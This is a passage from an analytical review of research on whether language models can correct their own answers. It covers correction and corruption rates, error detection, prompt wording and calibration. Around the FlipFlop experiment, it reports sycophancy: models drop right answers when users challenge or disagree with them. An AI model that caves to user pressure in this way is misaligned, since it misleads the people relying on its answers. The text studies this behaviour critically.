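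They acknowledge that U can lie below the initial accuracy and blame poor prompts such as "Are you sure?". But a high initial accuracy is enough to cause this. GPT-4 Turbo's rates on GSM8K, which come from simply asking the question again, give a U of 88.2% and an a of 0.729. By the formula, accuracy falls from 93.6% to 92.1% after one round, 91.1% after two and 89.3% after five. The match with the measured 92.1% does not test the theory, because the rates come from that same round. Only the later rounds would test it, and the 2025 paper's curves for GPT-4 Turbo appear to cover BoolQ rather than GSM8K.

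Losses from a small corruption rate add up over several rounds. Liu and Meng found that GPT-4o-mini, with a corruption rate of 2%, lost 6.2 points. A single round at that rate could lower the score by at most about 2 points, so most of the loss must have come from later rounds.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the rates stay constant. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama3-8B, and their predicted curves closely matched five rounds of measurements. But the correction rate should fall in later rounds, because the easy errors are corrected first. Suppose all the first answers on a test are wrong. In each round, reflection has a 50% chance of correcting each wrong answer in one half of the test, but it never corrects any in the other half, and it never spoils a correct answer. The correction rate in round 1 is 25%, so the formula predicts that accuracy will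 eventually reach 100%. The true limit is 50%, because half of the questions are never corrected.

For the same reason, their result that accuracy reaches 100% when an oracle label protects every right answer holds only if the model has some chance of answering each question correctly. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* found that further passes, up to five, added almost no information after the first revision. That decline is faster than the formula gives for typical rates, although information gain is not the same as accuracy.

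### What published totals hide

Most studies report only accuracy before and after the review, which gives the difference between the number of corrections and corruptions but not either number. Reitich illustrates the problem with Huang and colleagues' GPT-4 result on GSM8K, where the model went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. The model started with 9 wrong answers, so it may have corrected anywhere from 0 to 9 of them and corrupted from 8 to 17 right ones. The corruption rate is therefore between 4% and 9%, but the correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

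The same reasoning applies to ChatGPT's HotpotQA loss. If the hand-graded scores cover the same 1,000 questions, the fall from 803 right answers to 762 is consistent with 0 to 197 corrections and 41 to 238 corruptions. The corruption rate could be anywhere from 5% to 30%.

As a remedy, Reitich proposes a paired audit, in which the researcher grades the same tasks before and after a precisely specified step, using the same right-or-wrong rule, and publishes the counts for all four before-and-after outcomes. The resulting rates describe that step on those tasks and are not fixed traits of the model. Reitich demonstrates this on 500 arithmetic problems by giving one model another model's worked solution, which is a form of external feedback. Llama 3.2, given Mistral's solutions, corrected 32 of 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With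 the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The two runs differed in their correction and spoiling rates as well as in their starting accuracy.

Rates also depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Reitich measured them on arithmetic problems of five depths (how many operations are nested inside one another) and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of depths, the predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When the new problems all had a single depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth reduced that error to 3.8 points.

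Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025; not the Li of the TruthfulQA and HotpotQA study) reports that GPT-3.5, which started at 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its wrong answers, while a DeepSeek model that started at 94% corrected 16.7%. At those rates, GPT-3.5 would break even if it spoiled 13.8% of its right answers, but DeepSeek would break even at only about 1.1%. The paper attributes the lower correction rate to stronger models making "deeper" errors, though the questions a strong model still gets wrong may simply be the hardest ones.

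Even complete counts do not show why an answer changed. If the second answer were just a fresh sample, expected accuracy would stay the same however many answers flipped. Claude Haiku 4.5's results on BBEH, the set of hard reasoning tasks, look much like this. Its correction rate was about 20% and its corruption rate about 38%, so it would break even at a baseline accuracy of 34.1%, very close to its actual baseline of 35.0%. We cannot tell from the identity whether a review did equal amounts of good and harm or merely resampled the answers.

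### Can the baseline alone explain the split?

ChatGPT started at 66.8 on TruthfulQA and 80.3 on HotpotQA. If the TruthfulQA score is a percentage of questions, the correction rate had to be only twice the corruption rate to break even there, against 4.1 times on HotpotQA. The same correction and corruption rates could produce both results. At about 56% and 19% respectively, accuracy rises 6 points from 66.8% and falls about 4 from 80.3%.

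Those rates are possible but rather high. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 59% of its errors on BoolQ, where switching the answer is enough to correct an error, and between 17% and 34% on the other five datasets.

LLaMA-2 is harder to explain this way. It scored about 61 on both tests before reflection, yet reflection raised its TruthfulQA score and lowered its HotpotQA accuracy. The same correction and corruption rates on both tests could not produce both changes. But the 5.6-point gap between the changes is only about 1.7 standard errors, and the tests use different scoring methods, so this evidence is suggestive at best. If the gap is real, LLaMA-2 must have corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers on HotpotQA, spoiled a larger share of its right ones, or both.

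## Whether a model can find its own errors

Reflection corrects a wrong answer only if the model rejects it and finds the right one, but it corrupts a right answer whenever the model replaces it with a different one. Correction and corruption rates therefore depend heavily on how well the model judges its own answers during the critique.

### Detection, repair and false alarms

Three more rates help to separate judging from fixing. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the review flags as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. The repair rate is the share of detected errors that the revision makes right. If the model changes every answer it flags and leaves the rest alone, then

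correction rate = detection rate × repair rate

corruption rate = false-alarm rate

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, then reviews its answers and flags 60% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. That is 120 of each. If it replaced all 120 flagged right answers with wrong ones, its accuracy would stay at 80% even if it corrected every error it flagged. If it corrected only half of those errors, its accuracy would fall to 74%.

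This review judges 80% of the answers correctly. A review that approved every answer would be just as accurate and would do no harm.

### With and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer at first. In 2023 they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using the answer key as an oracle label, then tested them and two more models without it. They ran GPT-3.5 on the full test sets and, to save money, ran the other models on random samples. The HotpotQA test was closed-book and scored by exact match.

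| Model | Test | Questions | No review | With answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 1,319 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 100 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 200 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 200 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
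| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 100 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 200 | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 200 | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | GSM8K | 200 | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | CommonsenseQA | 200 | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Without the answer key, all ten scores were lower after two rounds of review than with none. Ten scores would rarely all move in the same direction by chance, but several of the drops are too small to mean much on their own. GPT-3.5 answered about 11 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly after the first round, which is less than one standard error. GPT-4 fell from 49 to 43 on HotpotQA, a difference of six questions, and each of those scores has a standard error of about 5 points.

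GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review, a drop far too large to be chance. The model must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options on this test often seem somewhat relevant to the question, so a request to review can push the model towards one of them. The wording of the request probably contributed too.

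The gain on CommonsenseQA with the answer key is also less impressive than it looks. GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its wrong answers, but the key had already ruled out its first choice, and guessing randomly among the other four options would have corrected 50% within two tries.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time over two rounds of self-review. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct an error.

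One of its successful corrections shows that a model can fix an answer even when its critique misidentifies the error. In the problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't show up. She has invited 16 friends, and bags cost $2 each. The model first removed the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. In its review, it said its mistake was using 0.75 bags per guest, although that figure is given in the problem. It then redid the calculation, applied the reduction once and got the right answer, $24.

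In another example, the model was asked how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. Its first answer, $75, was right, but when it reviewed that answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation, and its correction failed.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models cannot properly judge their own reasoning. They also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on judgment. If the first answer is already the model's best response to the prompt, a request to review it adds no useful information and can only lead the model away from it. This assumes that the model used its full abilities in the first answer, which is doubtful when the prompt limited the answer to one or two words.

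Their test of the concept-coverage task from Self-Refine supports the second explanation. When they reran the original prompts, review raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%, but when they used a clearer first prompt, review lowered coverage. The drop is notable because whether a paragraph contains a list of words is among the easiest things to check.

### Finding an error and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle and marked the first wrong step in each. For four of the five kinds, at least three people without special expertise checked each solution. They agreed almost perfectly, so the errors were fairly plain to a careful reader.

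Five models then had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.9% overall when it judged one step at a time. PaLM 2, the only model that judged its own work, scored at most 24.7%. Most of these results therefore show how well a model finds another model's errors, which may be easier or harder to find than its own.

When the models judged each step separately, they more often reported errors in error-free solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. If a model wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will report errors in 46% of error-free 12-step solutions (1 − 0.95^12).

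To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its errors, they gave it the true location of the first error in its own solution. The model rewrote that step, trying up to eight times to produce a different one, and then continued from there. For comparison, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. The table shows the best error-finding score for each puzzle, followed by the share of wrong answers that became right and the share of right answers that became wrong.

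| Puzzle | Best error finder | Corrected, true location | Spoiled, true location | Corrected, random location | Spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 44.3 | 23.5 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 90.7 | 43.9 | 6.7 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 75.0 | 36.9 | 11.4 | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| Closing brackets | 44.3 | 18.1 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 15.9 |

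Knowing an error's true location roughly doubled the correction rate on most puzzles and more than tripled it on closing brackets. This is good evidence that finding errors is a bottleneck, but weaker evidence for the title's claim that models "can correct" errors, because most wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle. The shares of right answers that became wrong are very uncertain, since four of the puzzles had only 45 right answers each.

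Even when a model has perfect information about its errors, trying to correct them can lower accuracy. In one word-sorting solution, the model dropped a word in step 4 but still gave the right final order, so rewriting from step 4 could not improve the answer and might have made it wrong. On the shuffled-objects puzzle, the measured rates imply that correction helps only if baseline accuracy is below about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that accuracy would rise from 50% to 68.6%, but would fall from 99% to 92.8%.

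They also simulated error finders of varying quality. On most puzzles, the gains began to exceed the losses once the finder was right about 60–70% of the time. GPT-4, at 52.9%, was below that range, and so was a small model they trained to find errors, although the small model beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) suggests that being able to solve a problem isn't enough to find an error in someone else's solution. It tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which scores 96.8% on GSM8K. The models struggled to locate the first error in a math solution, even when the prompt included a correct solution.

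### When checking is easier than solving

Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one, because it only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box, while solving requires a search. For other questions, checking an answer is almost the same task as finding it. To check that James Henry Miller's wife was American, one has to find out again who she was and what her nationality was. A model without source passages has to do this from the same memory that produced the answer.

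Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models benefit from checking their own work. For each question, they sampled 128 answers from a model, had the same model judge each one, and kept those it judged best. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. A gap of zero means the model's judgments didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

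On 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the gap was close to zero. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering changed this by at most 0.3 percentage points. Song and colleagues explain that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so a check adds little. The published summary of this test covers only one judging method, in which the model labels an answer correct or incorrect without writing out its reasoning. Song and colleagues found this method less stable than written reasoning on mathematics.

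The gap was much larger on Sudoku, but only for the largest models. On 288 small puzzles, filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%, while the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. Even when answers are easy to check in principle, filtering helps only if the model can check them.

These experiments select among finished answers without having the model critique or revise them. They measure how well a model judges answers, which reflection requires, but a model that judges well could still revise badly.

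Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found more encouraging results for factual questions. In *The Future of Facts*, they trained eight small open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the original facts sooner than the ability to recognise them.

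They found the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both recall and recognise the best-covered facts, recognise but not recall less well-covered ones, and do neither for the most obscure.

Davidson and colleagues mostly have models judge candidate answers supplied to them, including the true one, while Song and colleagues have models judge their own attempts. In an ordinary review, the model sees only its own answer, so it may recognise that the answer is false but be unable to correct it because it can't recall the true one. Recognition should be more useful when the model has several sampled answers to choose from and one of them is right.

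Models can also accept wrong answers when checking them. Davidson and colleagues trained models on an invented fact, then continued training on a version with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but when asked to check a proposed answer, they often accepted both the old one and the new one. Such a model might well approve an outdated answer during a review.

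*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could pick the best of their own answers. It compared a model's choice with a random pick from the same samples, so any improvement had to come from the model's judgment. The model's choice was not significantly better than the random pick in 54 of 56 tests, which covered mathematics, trivia, instruction-following and TruthfulQA.

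On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 65.7% to 66.1% and GPT-4 Turbo from 77.4% to 79.1%. Both differences could be due to chance. Such small gains make it less likely that reflection helps on TruthfulQA mainly because models recognise their own false answers.

The count of 54 may overstate the failure, because some of the p-values don't fit the stated sample sizes. LLaMA-3 70B gained 1.1 points on trivia, with a p-value of 0.09. That gain is about 197 more correct answers on the stated 17,944 questions. McNemar's test would give a p-value that high only if more than 20,000 answers had switched between right and wrong, which is impossible with so few questions. Some tests probably used fewer questions than stated and so could easily have missed small gains. The gains were small in any case, and the strongest models usually did slightly better than a random pick.

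Jiang and colleagues also made the wrong answers easier to spot. They replaced wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, and they multiplied or divided wrong mathematics answers by 100. The models then chose much better on trivia and also improved on mathematics. This suggests that models can reject an absurd answer but struggle with their own errors, which tend to be plausible.

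Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the research in June 2024 and found no successful self-correction on general tasks when the feedback came only from a prompted model. They did find it in systems with reliable external feedback, in models trained extensively for correction, and on a few unusually suitable tasks.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Stronger models should be better judges, but their errors may also be harder to spot. Li calls this the error depth hypothesis. Weaker models make many shallow mistakes, such as slips in arithmetic, which they can fix on a second look. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but these more often come from misreading the problem or choosing the wrong approach.

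The evidence comes from 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. The model reviewed only its wrong answers, and the hint was its own guess at where the error was.

| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected without hint | Corrected with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

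DeepSeek, the strongest model, had the lowest correction rate without a hint, but that rate is based on five corrections. Its 95% confidence interval, 6% to 35%, includes the rates of both other models, so the experiment can't establish that DeepSeek's errors were harder to correct.

The data on error types are even weaker. Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, but each model classified its own errors. DeepSeek's shares of 44%, 33% and 22% also can't come from 30 errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%, though they would fit a sample of nine.

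Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of its errors but corrected 43, so it must have corrected at least 28 that it hadn't flagged when asked for a verdict. Like GPT-3.5 with the gift bags, it seems to have simply solved the problems again. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its errors, but a model that called every answer wrong would flag 100%, and Li didn't test how often GPT-3.5 would flag right answers.

The hints made GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku much worse. True error locations had helped PaLM 2, so the other two models probably guessed the wrong locations and then relied on them. DeepSeek corrected three more answers with hints than without, too few to be evidence of a benefit.

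Song and colleagues provide better evidence on both sides. When they kept the judging model fixed and used stronger models to write the answers, filtering helped less. They think this is because the stronger models' errors were harder to detect, although stronger models' answers also leave less room for improvement. When each model judged its own answers to mathematics problems by writing out its reasoning, larger models achieved a greater share of the possible improvement. On those tests, at least, the models' judgment improved faster than their errors became harder to detect.

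### Confidence after a second look

If a model could tell which of its answers were doubtful, it could review only those. Li and colleagues tested in a simple way whether a model can do this, using questions from HotpotQA. They chose 20 questions for which all ten sampled answers were right and 20 for which all ten were wrong. They then asked the model to rate its understanding of the question and answer from −5 to 5. It typically gave a 4 or 5 in both groups.

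This result is discouraging, but the test was small and its prompt was poorly worded. The prompt defined 5 as extreme certainty that the model understood the question, and a model can understand a question and still get it wrong. Li and colleagues also say they tried to use GPT-4 for this, although ChatGPT wrote the answers in their main experiment. If GPT-4 did the rating, it may have been judging ChatGPT's answers as if they were its own.

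A model's scores for its own answers can be useful even when most are high, if wrong answers get slightly lower scores. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own mathematics answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Filtering answers by these scores still improved the accuracy of the medium-sized and large models.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three early-2025 reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer. Each model answered difficult questions and stated its confidence. In a fresh session, the same model read its earlier reasoning and gave a new confidence rating, but it could not change its answer.

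They measured calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To calculate the calibration error, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between average confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

The second look improved calibration for OpenAI's o3-mini and for DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that were very hard for all the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated of the three at the start, but the second look made it more overconfident. The share of its confidence ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

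Averaged over the models, a neutral request to reconsider the reasoning slightly increased the calibration error, while a request to identify flaws reduced it. On one chemistry question that o3-mini and Claude both got wrong, o3-mini's confidence stayed at 95% after the neutral request but dropped to 75% or 80% when it was asked for flaws. Claude's confidence rose from 90% to 95% under all three versions of the request.

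A model can become better calibrated without finding its errors. Suppose a model is right 35% of the time but always states 90% confidence, so its calibration error is 55 points. If reviewing its answers lowers its confidence to 60% on every one, the calibration error falls to 25 points, but right and wrong answers still have the same confidence. For confidence to show which answers to revise, it would have to fall further on wrong answers than on right ones, and calibration error doesn't measure that.

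## How the wording of the prompt pushes a model to change its answer

A model can drop a right answer during revision even when its critique contained no real objection. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from CommonsenseQA about where you can find a snake in tall grass. The model first correctly answers "field". When prompted to find problems with this answer, it adds that snakes also live in forests and near water, but repeats that the answer should be "field". It is then prompted to improve its answer based on the problems it found, and it switches to "tropical forest".

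The model judged the answer correctly in its critique, so misjudgment can't fully explain why it switched. Both requests implied that there was a problem, and the remark about forests stayed in the prompt, where it could influence the final answer. When a procedure samples several answers, including wrong ones in the prompt can also make the model less likely to choose the right one.

### Confident and critical prompts

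Yang and colleagues tested the effect of wording on Llama3-8B by comparing three prompts. The first asked the question again, as in their main experiments. The second, a confident prompt, began "I think your answer is likely to be correct" and asked for a refined answer. The third, a critical prompt, was "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again."

Across three tests, the confident prompt lowered the correction rate by an average of 14.7 points and the corruption rate by 5.3. The critical prompt raised the correction rate by an average of 19.4 points and the corruption rate by 23.1. The table also shows the accuracy after review, calculated from these rates and the model's accuracy before review.

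| Test | Prompt | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ask again | 44.9 | 8.3 | 71.0 | 78.1 |
| GSM8K | Confident | 32.9 | 6.5 | 71.0 | 75.9 |
| GSM8K | Critical | 47.9 | 22.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 |
| MMLU | Ask again | 13.1 | 5.1 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| MMLU | Confident | 2.0 | 1.0 | 62.2 | 62.3 |
| MMLU | Critical | 36.0 | 28.9 | 62.2 | 57.8 |
| BoolQ | Ask again | 29.8 | 14.0 | 62.3 | 64.8 |
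| BoolQ | Confident | 8.9 | 3.9 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| BoolQ | Critical | 62.3 | 45.4 | 62.3 | 57.5 |

(The 36.0 for MMLU follows from the 22.9-point rise that Yang and colleagues report.)

Simply asking again gave the highest accuracy on all three tests. The critical prompt corrected the most errors, but accuracy fell after the review on every test.

The BoolQ results show why most clearly, because changing a yes/no answer always makes a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Compared with simply asking again, the critical prompt made the model change wrong answers 32.5 points more often and right answers 31.4 points more often. It made the model more likely to change its answer, almost regardless of whether that answer was right. Since most of the first answers were right, the extra changes spoiled more answers than they corrected.

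Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues included more examples of a model keeping a right answer, Llama3-8B changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but also corrected fewer mistakes. More examples of successful corrections had the opposite effect. With two examples of each kind, the model behaved much as it did with none.

Training can make a model extremely willing to change its answers. Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on BoolQ questions using only examples in which a wrong answer gets fixed. When asked to review, the trained model changed nearly every answer, right or wrong, and its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. When they trained on a mixture of fixed and kept answers instead, review raised accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. Unlike changing the prompt, training on the mixture improved both rates compared with ordinary training.

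In September 2026 Zhang published a broader comparison of five prompts on 11 models, applying each prompt to the same initial answers to BoolQ questions. Two prompts encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and one was described as neutral. All five lowered mean accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

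The neutral prompt leans towards keeping the answer, since it tells the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicts it. It is odd that the prompts that encouraged the model more to keep its answer did worse. Zhang gives no error bars for this comparison, so small differences between prompts may be due to chance. None of the five prompts simply repeated the question, which had worked best for Llama3-8B.

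### "Are you sure?"

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) studied challenges of this kind in the FlipFlop experiment, a set of 67,640 short conversations. Ten models each answered classification questions from up to seven tasks. A simulated user then challenged each answer, and the model either confirmed it or changed it. The user challenged right and wrong answers alike, so the challenge gave the model no information about whether its answer was right.

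Laban and colleagues report that the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy on average, although the averages of their published breakdowns are slightly lower. The wording of the challenge made a large difference:

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
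| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| Disagreement from a user who claims a PhD in linguistics | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| "My teacher told me this answer is wrong. Are you sure?" | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

Adding "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" made the models change right answers 29.6 percentage points more often and wrong answers 32.5 points more often. The critical prompt had a very similar effect on Llama3-8B. In both cases, the stronger wording increased changes to right answers about as much as changes to wrong ones.

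Laban and colleagues attribute the losses to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe even when it is wrong. This explanation suits the last three challenges, in which the user disagrees. It fits "Are you sure?" less well because that question expresses no opinion, although a model may still read it as polite disagreement.

Whether a model keeps its answer is weak evidence of whether the answer is right. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but when asked "Are you sure?", they still changed a quarter of their right answers. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) uses a model's willingness to keep its answer as one measure of its confidence.

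Laban and colleagues also tested models on TruthfulQA, where the challenges lowered accuracy by an average of 9.9 points. Li and colleagues found that reflection helped on the same dataset. The two results don't directly conflict, because Laban and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and most of their challenges expressed disagreement.

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Qingjie Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used a prompt closer to ordinary reflection: "Are you sure? Think and answer again." They ran it on all 3,270 questions in BoolQ's evaluation set. (Qingjie Zhang is not the Zhang who compared five prompts.) The correction rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures and corruption rates.

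| Model | Before | After | Corruption rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6 | 62.5 | 34.0 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 79.2 | 11.3 | 29 |
| o1-preview | 83.6 | 78.7 | 13.2 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 49.2 | 58.8 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78.2 | 69.0 | 28.5 | 60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 7.9 | 23 |

All these models lost accuracy. After one challenge, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on yes/no questions. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 lost only 1.6 points, but o1-preview lost as much as GPT-4o.

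The researchers also continued the challenges for ten rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. Picking yes or no at random each time would have produced that many changes on at most about 17% of the questions. Each challenge seems to have acted as a cue to give the other answer. In the single-round test, the model changed only about 39% of its answers, so earlier switches in the conversation probably made later ones more likely.

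### How the added text affects the answer

Zhang and colleagues examined how a challenge affects a model internally, using a tool that turns the model's internal state at each layer into a provisional answer. In Llama-3-8B, the balance between the right and wrong answers developed in much the same way after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong." They conclude that "Are you sure?" implies to the model that its answer is wrong. The similarity is some evidence for this, but any second request might have a similar effect. Testing the model with a plain repeat of the original question would help to settle this.

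They also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the final answer by removing it and measuring how the answer's probability changed. When a model abandoned a right answer, the request to review most often contributed the most. When it kept a right answer, its own first answer never contributed the most, even though the two answers were the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the question after the request. This is sensible because Llama3-8B did well when Yang and colleagues simply asked it the question again.

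Added text can also help. Liu and colleagues (not the Liu who wrote with Meng) compare reflection to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In both, the final answer depends on all the text before it, so a sound critique should make a right answer more likely.

On this account, the order of verdict and reasons in a critique matters, because a model that first writes that an answer is wrong will tend to follow with reasons that support that verdict. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using first answers that contained no written reasoning. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.35% to 75.92% when the prompt asked for reasons first and fell to 74.77% when it asked for the verdict first. Both changes are in the expected direction, but each is only seven questions out of 1,221.

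An instruction that contains no facts can still affect a model's output. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that prompts asking a model to correct itself on moral grounds shifted its internal state in interpretable directions. Adding the same shift directly, without the prompt, steered the model's behaviour even further. This is good evidence that such shifts can cause changes in behaviour, although the experiments did not involve factual questions.

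### Competition between candidates

In Li and colleagues' procedure, the final call contains several candidate answers, so the model could simply choose the most common one. They measured how often it did this on HotpotQA, with ten candidates per question.

To get more wrong candidates, the researchers had ChatGPT change details in the passages and then answer from the altered versions. In one altered passage, Peggy Seeger is a British pop singer, so "British" becomes the natural answer to the question about James Henry Miller's wife. The researchers then put such answers in a prompt with the original passages.

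Without critiques, ChatGPT's final answer mostly followed the majority of the candidate answers, especially when that majority was large. With critiques, it followed the majority less often, whether the majority was right or wrong. This lowered accuracy when the majority was right.

Suppose seven candidates are "American", which is correct, and three are "British". A majority vote gives the right answer. But if the critiques are negative about "American" and positive about "British", the model may choose "British" despite the count. Critiques can also lead the model to the right answer when most candidates are wrong. Most of ChatGPT's HotpotQA answers were right, so there were far more right majorities to overturn than wrong ones, which could explain much of the accuracy it lost on that test.

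Li and colleagues suggest that the move away from voting reflects more sophisticated decisions, but critiques that merely distracted the model would also move it away from voting. Random departures from the majority also help when the majority is wrong and hurt when it is right.

The layout of the final prompt may add to the problem. Each candidate directly follows the critique of the previous one, so the model seems to have responded to each critique with a new answer. If the candidates differ, it also seems to have already changed its mind. Li and colleagues did not test other layouts.

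Mixtral, whose HotpotQA accuracy barely changed with reflection, also followed the majority about as often with critiques as without them.

### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu and colleagues argue that models can correct themselves and that earlier failures came from biased prompts and random sampling. They set the temperature to zero and tested three kinds of wording on four models and six datasets. The first, taken from Huang and colleagues, asked the model to find problems with its answer. The second asked whether the answer was correct and, if not, where its logic went wrong. The third, meant to be neutral, asked the model to verify whether the response was the most appropriate answer, and avoided words such as "problem", "correct" and "improve".

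| Model | Before | "Find problems" | "Is it correct?" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

The neutral prompt raised every model's average by about one point or less. Huang and colleagues had seen an older GPT-3.5's accuracy drop sharply on CommonsenseQA. On the same benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 149 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 32 wrong ones when asked to find problems. With the neutral prompt, it changed 11 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12, a net gain of one question in 1,221.

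But the few changes the model made with the neutral prompt were better targeted. It changed 9.9% of its wrong answers and 1.2% of its right ones, compared with 25.5% and 16.1% when it was asked to look for problems. So neutral wording can make a model more selective about which answers it changes, as well as more cautious.

The largest gain was on 100 HotpotQA questions, where the neutral prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 31% to 47%. Asking the model to find problems instead lowered its accuracy to 22%. The starting score is suspiciously low, since Zhang and colleagues measured 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 HotpotQA questions. Part of the gain may come from correcting the format of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo, which started at 88%, answered one more question correctly with the neutral prompt and eight fewer when asked to find problems.

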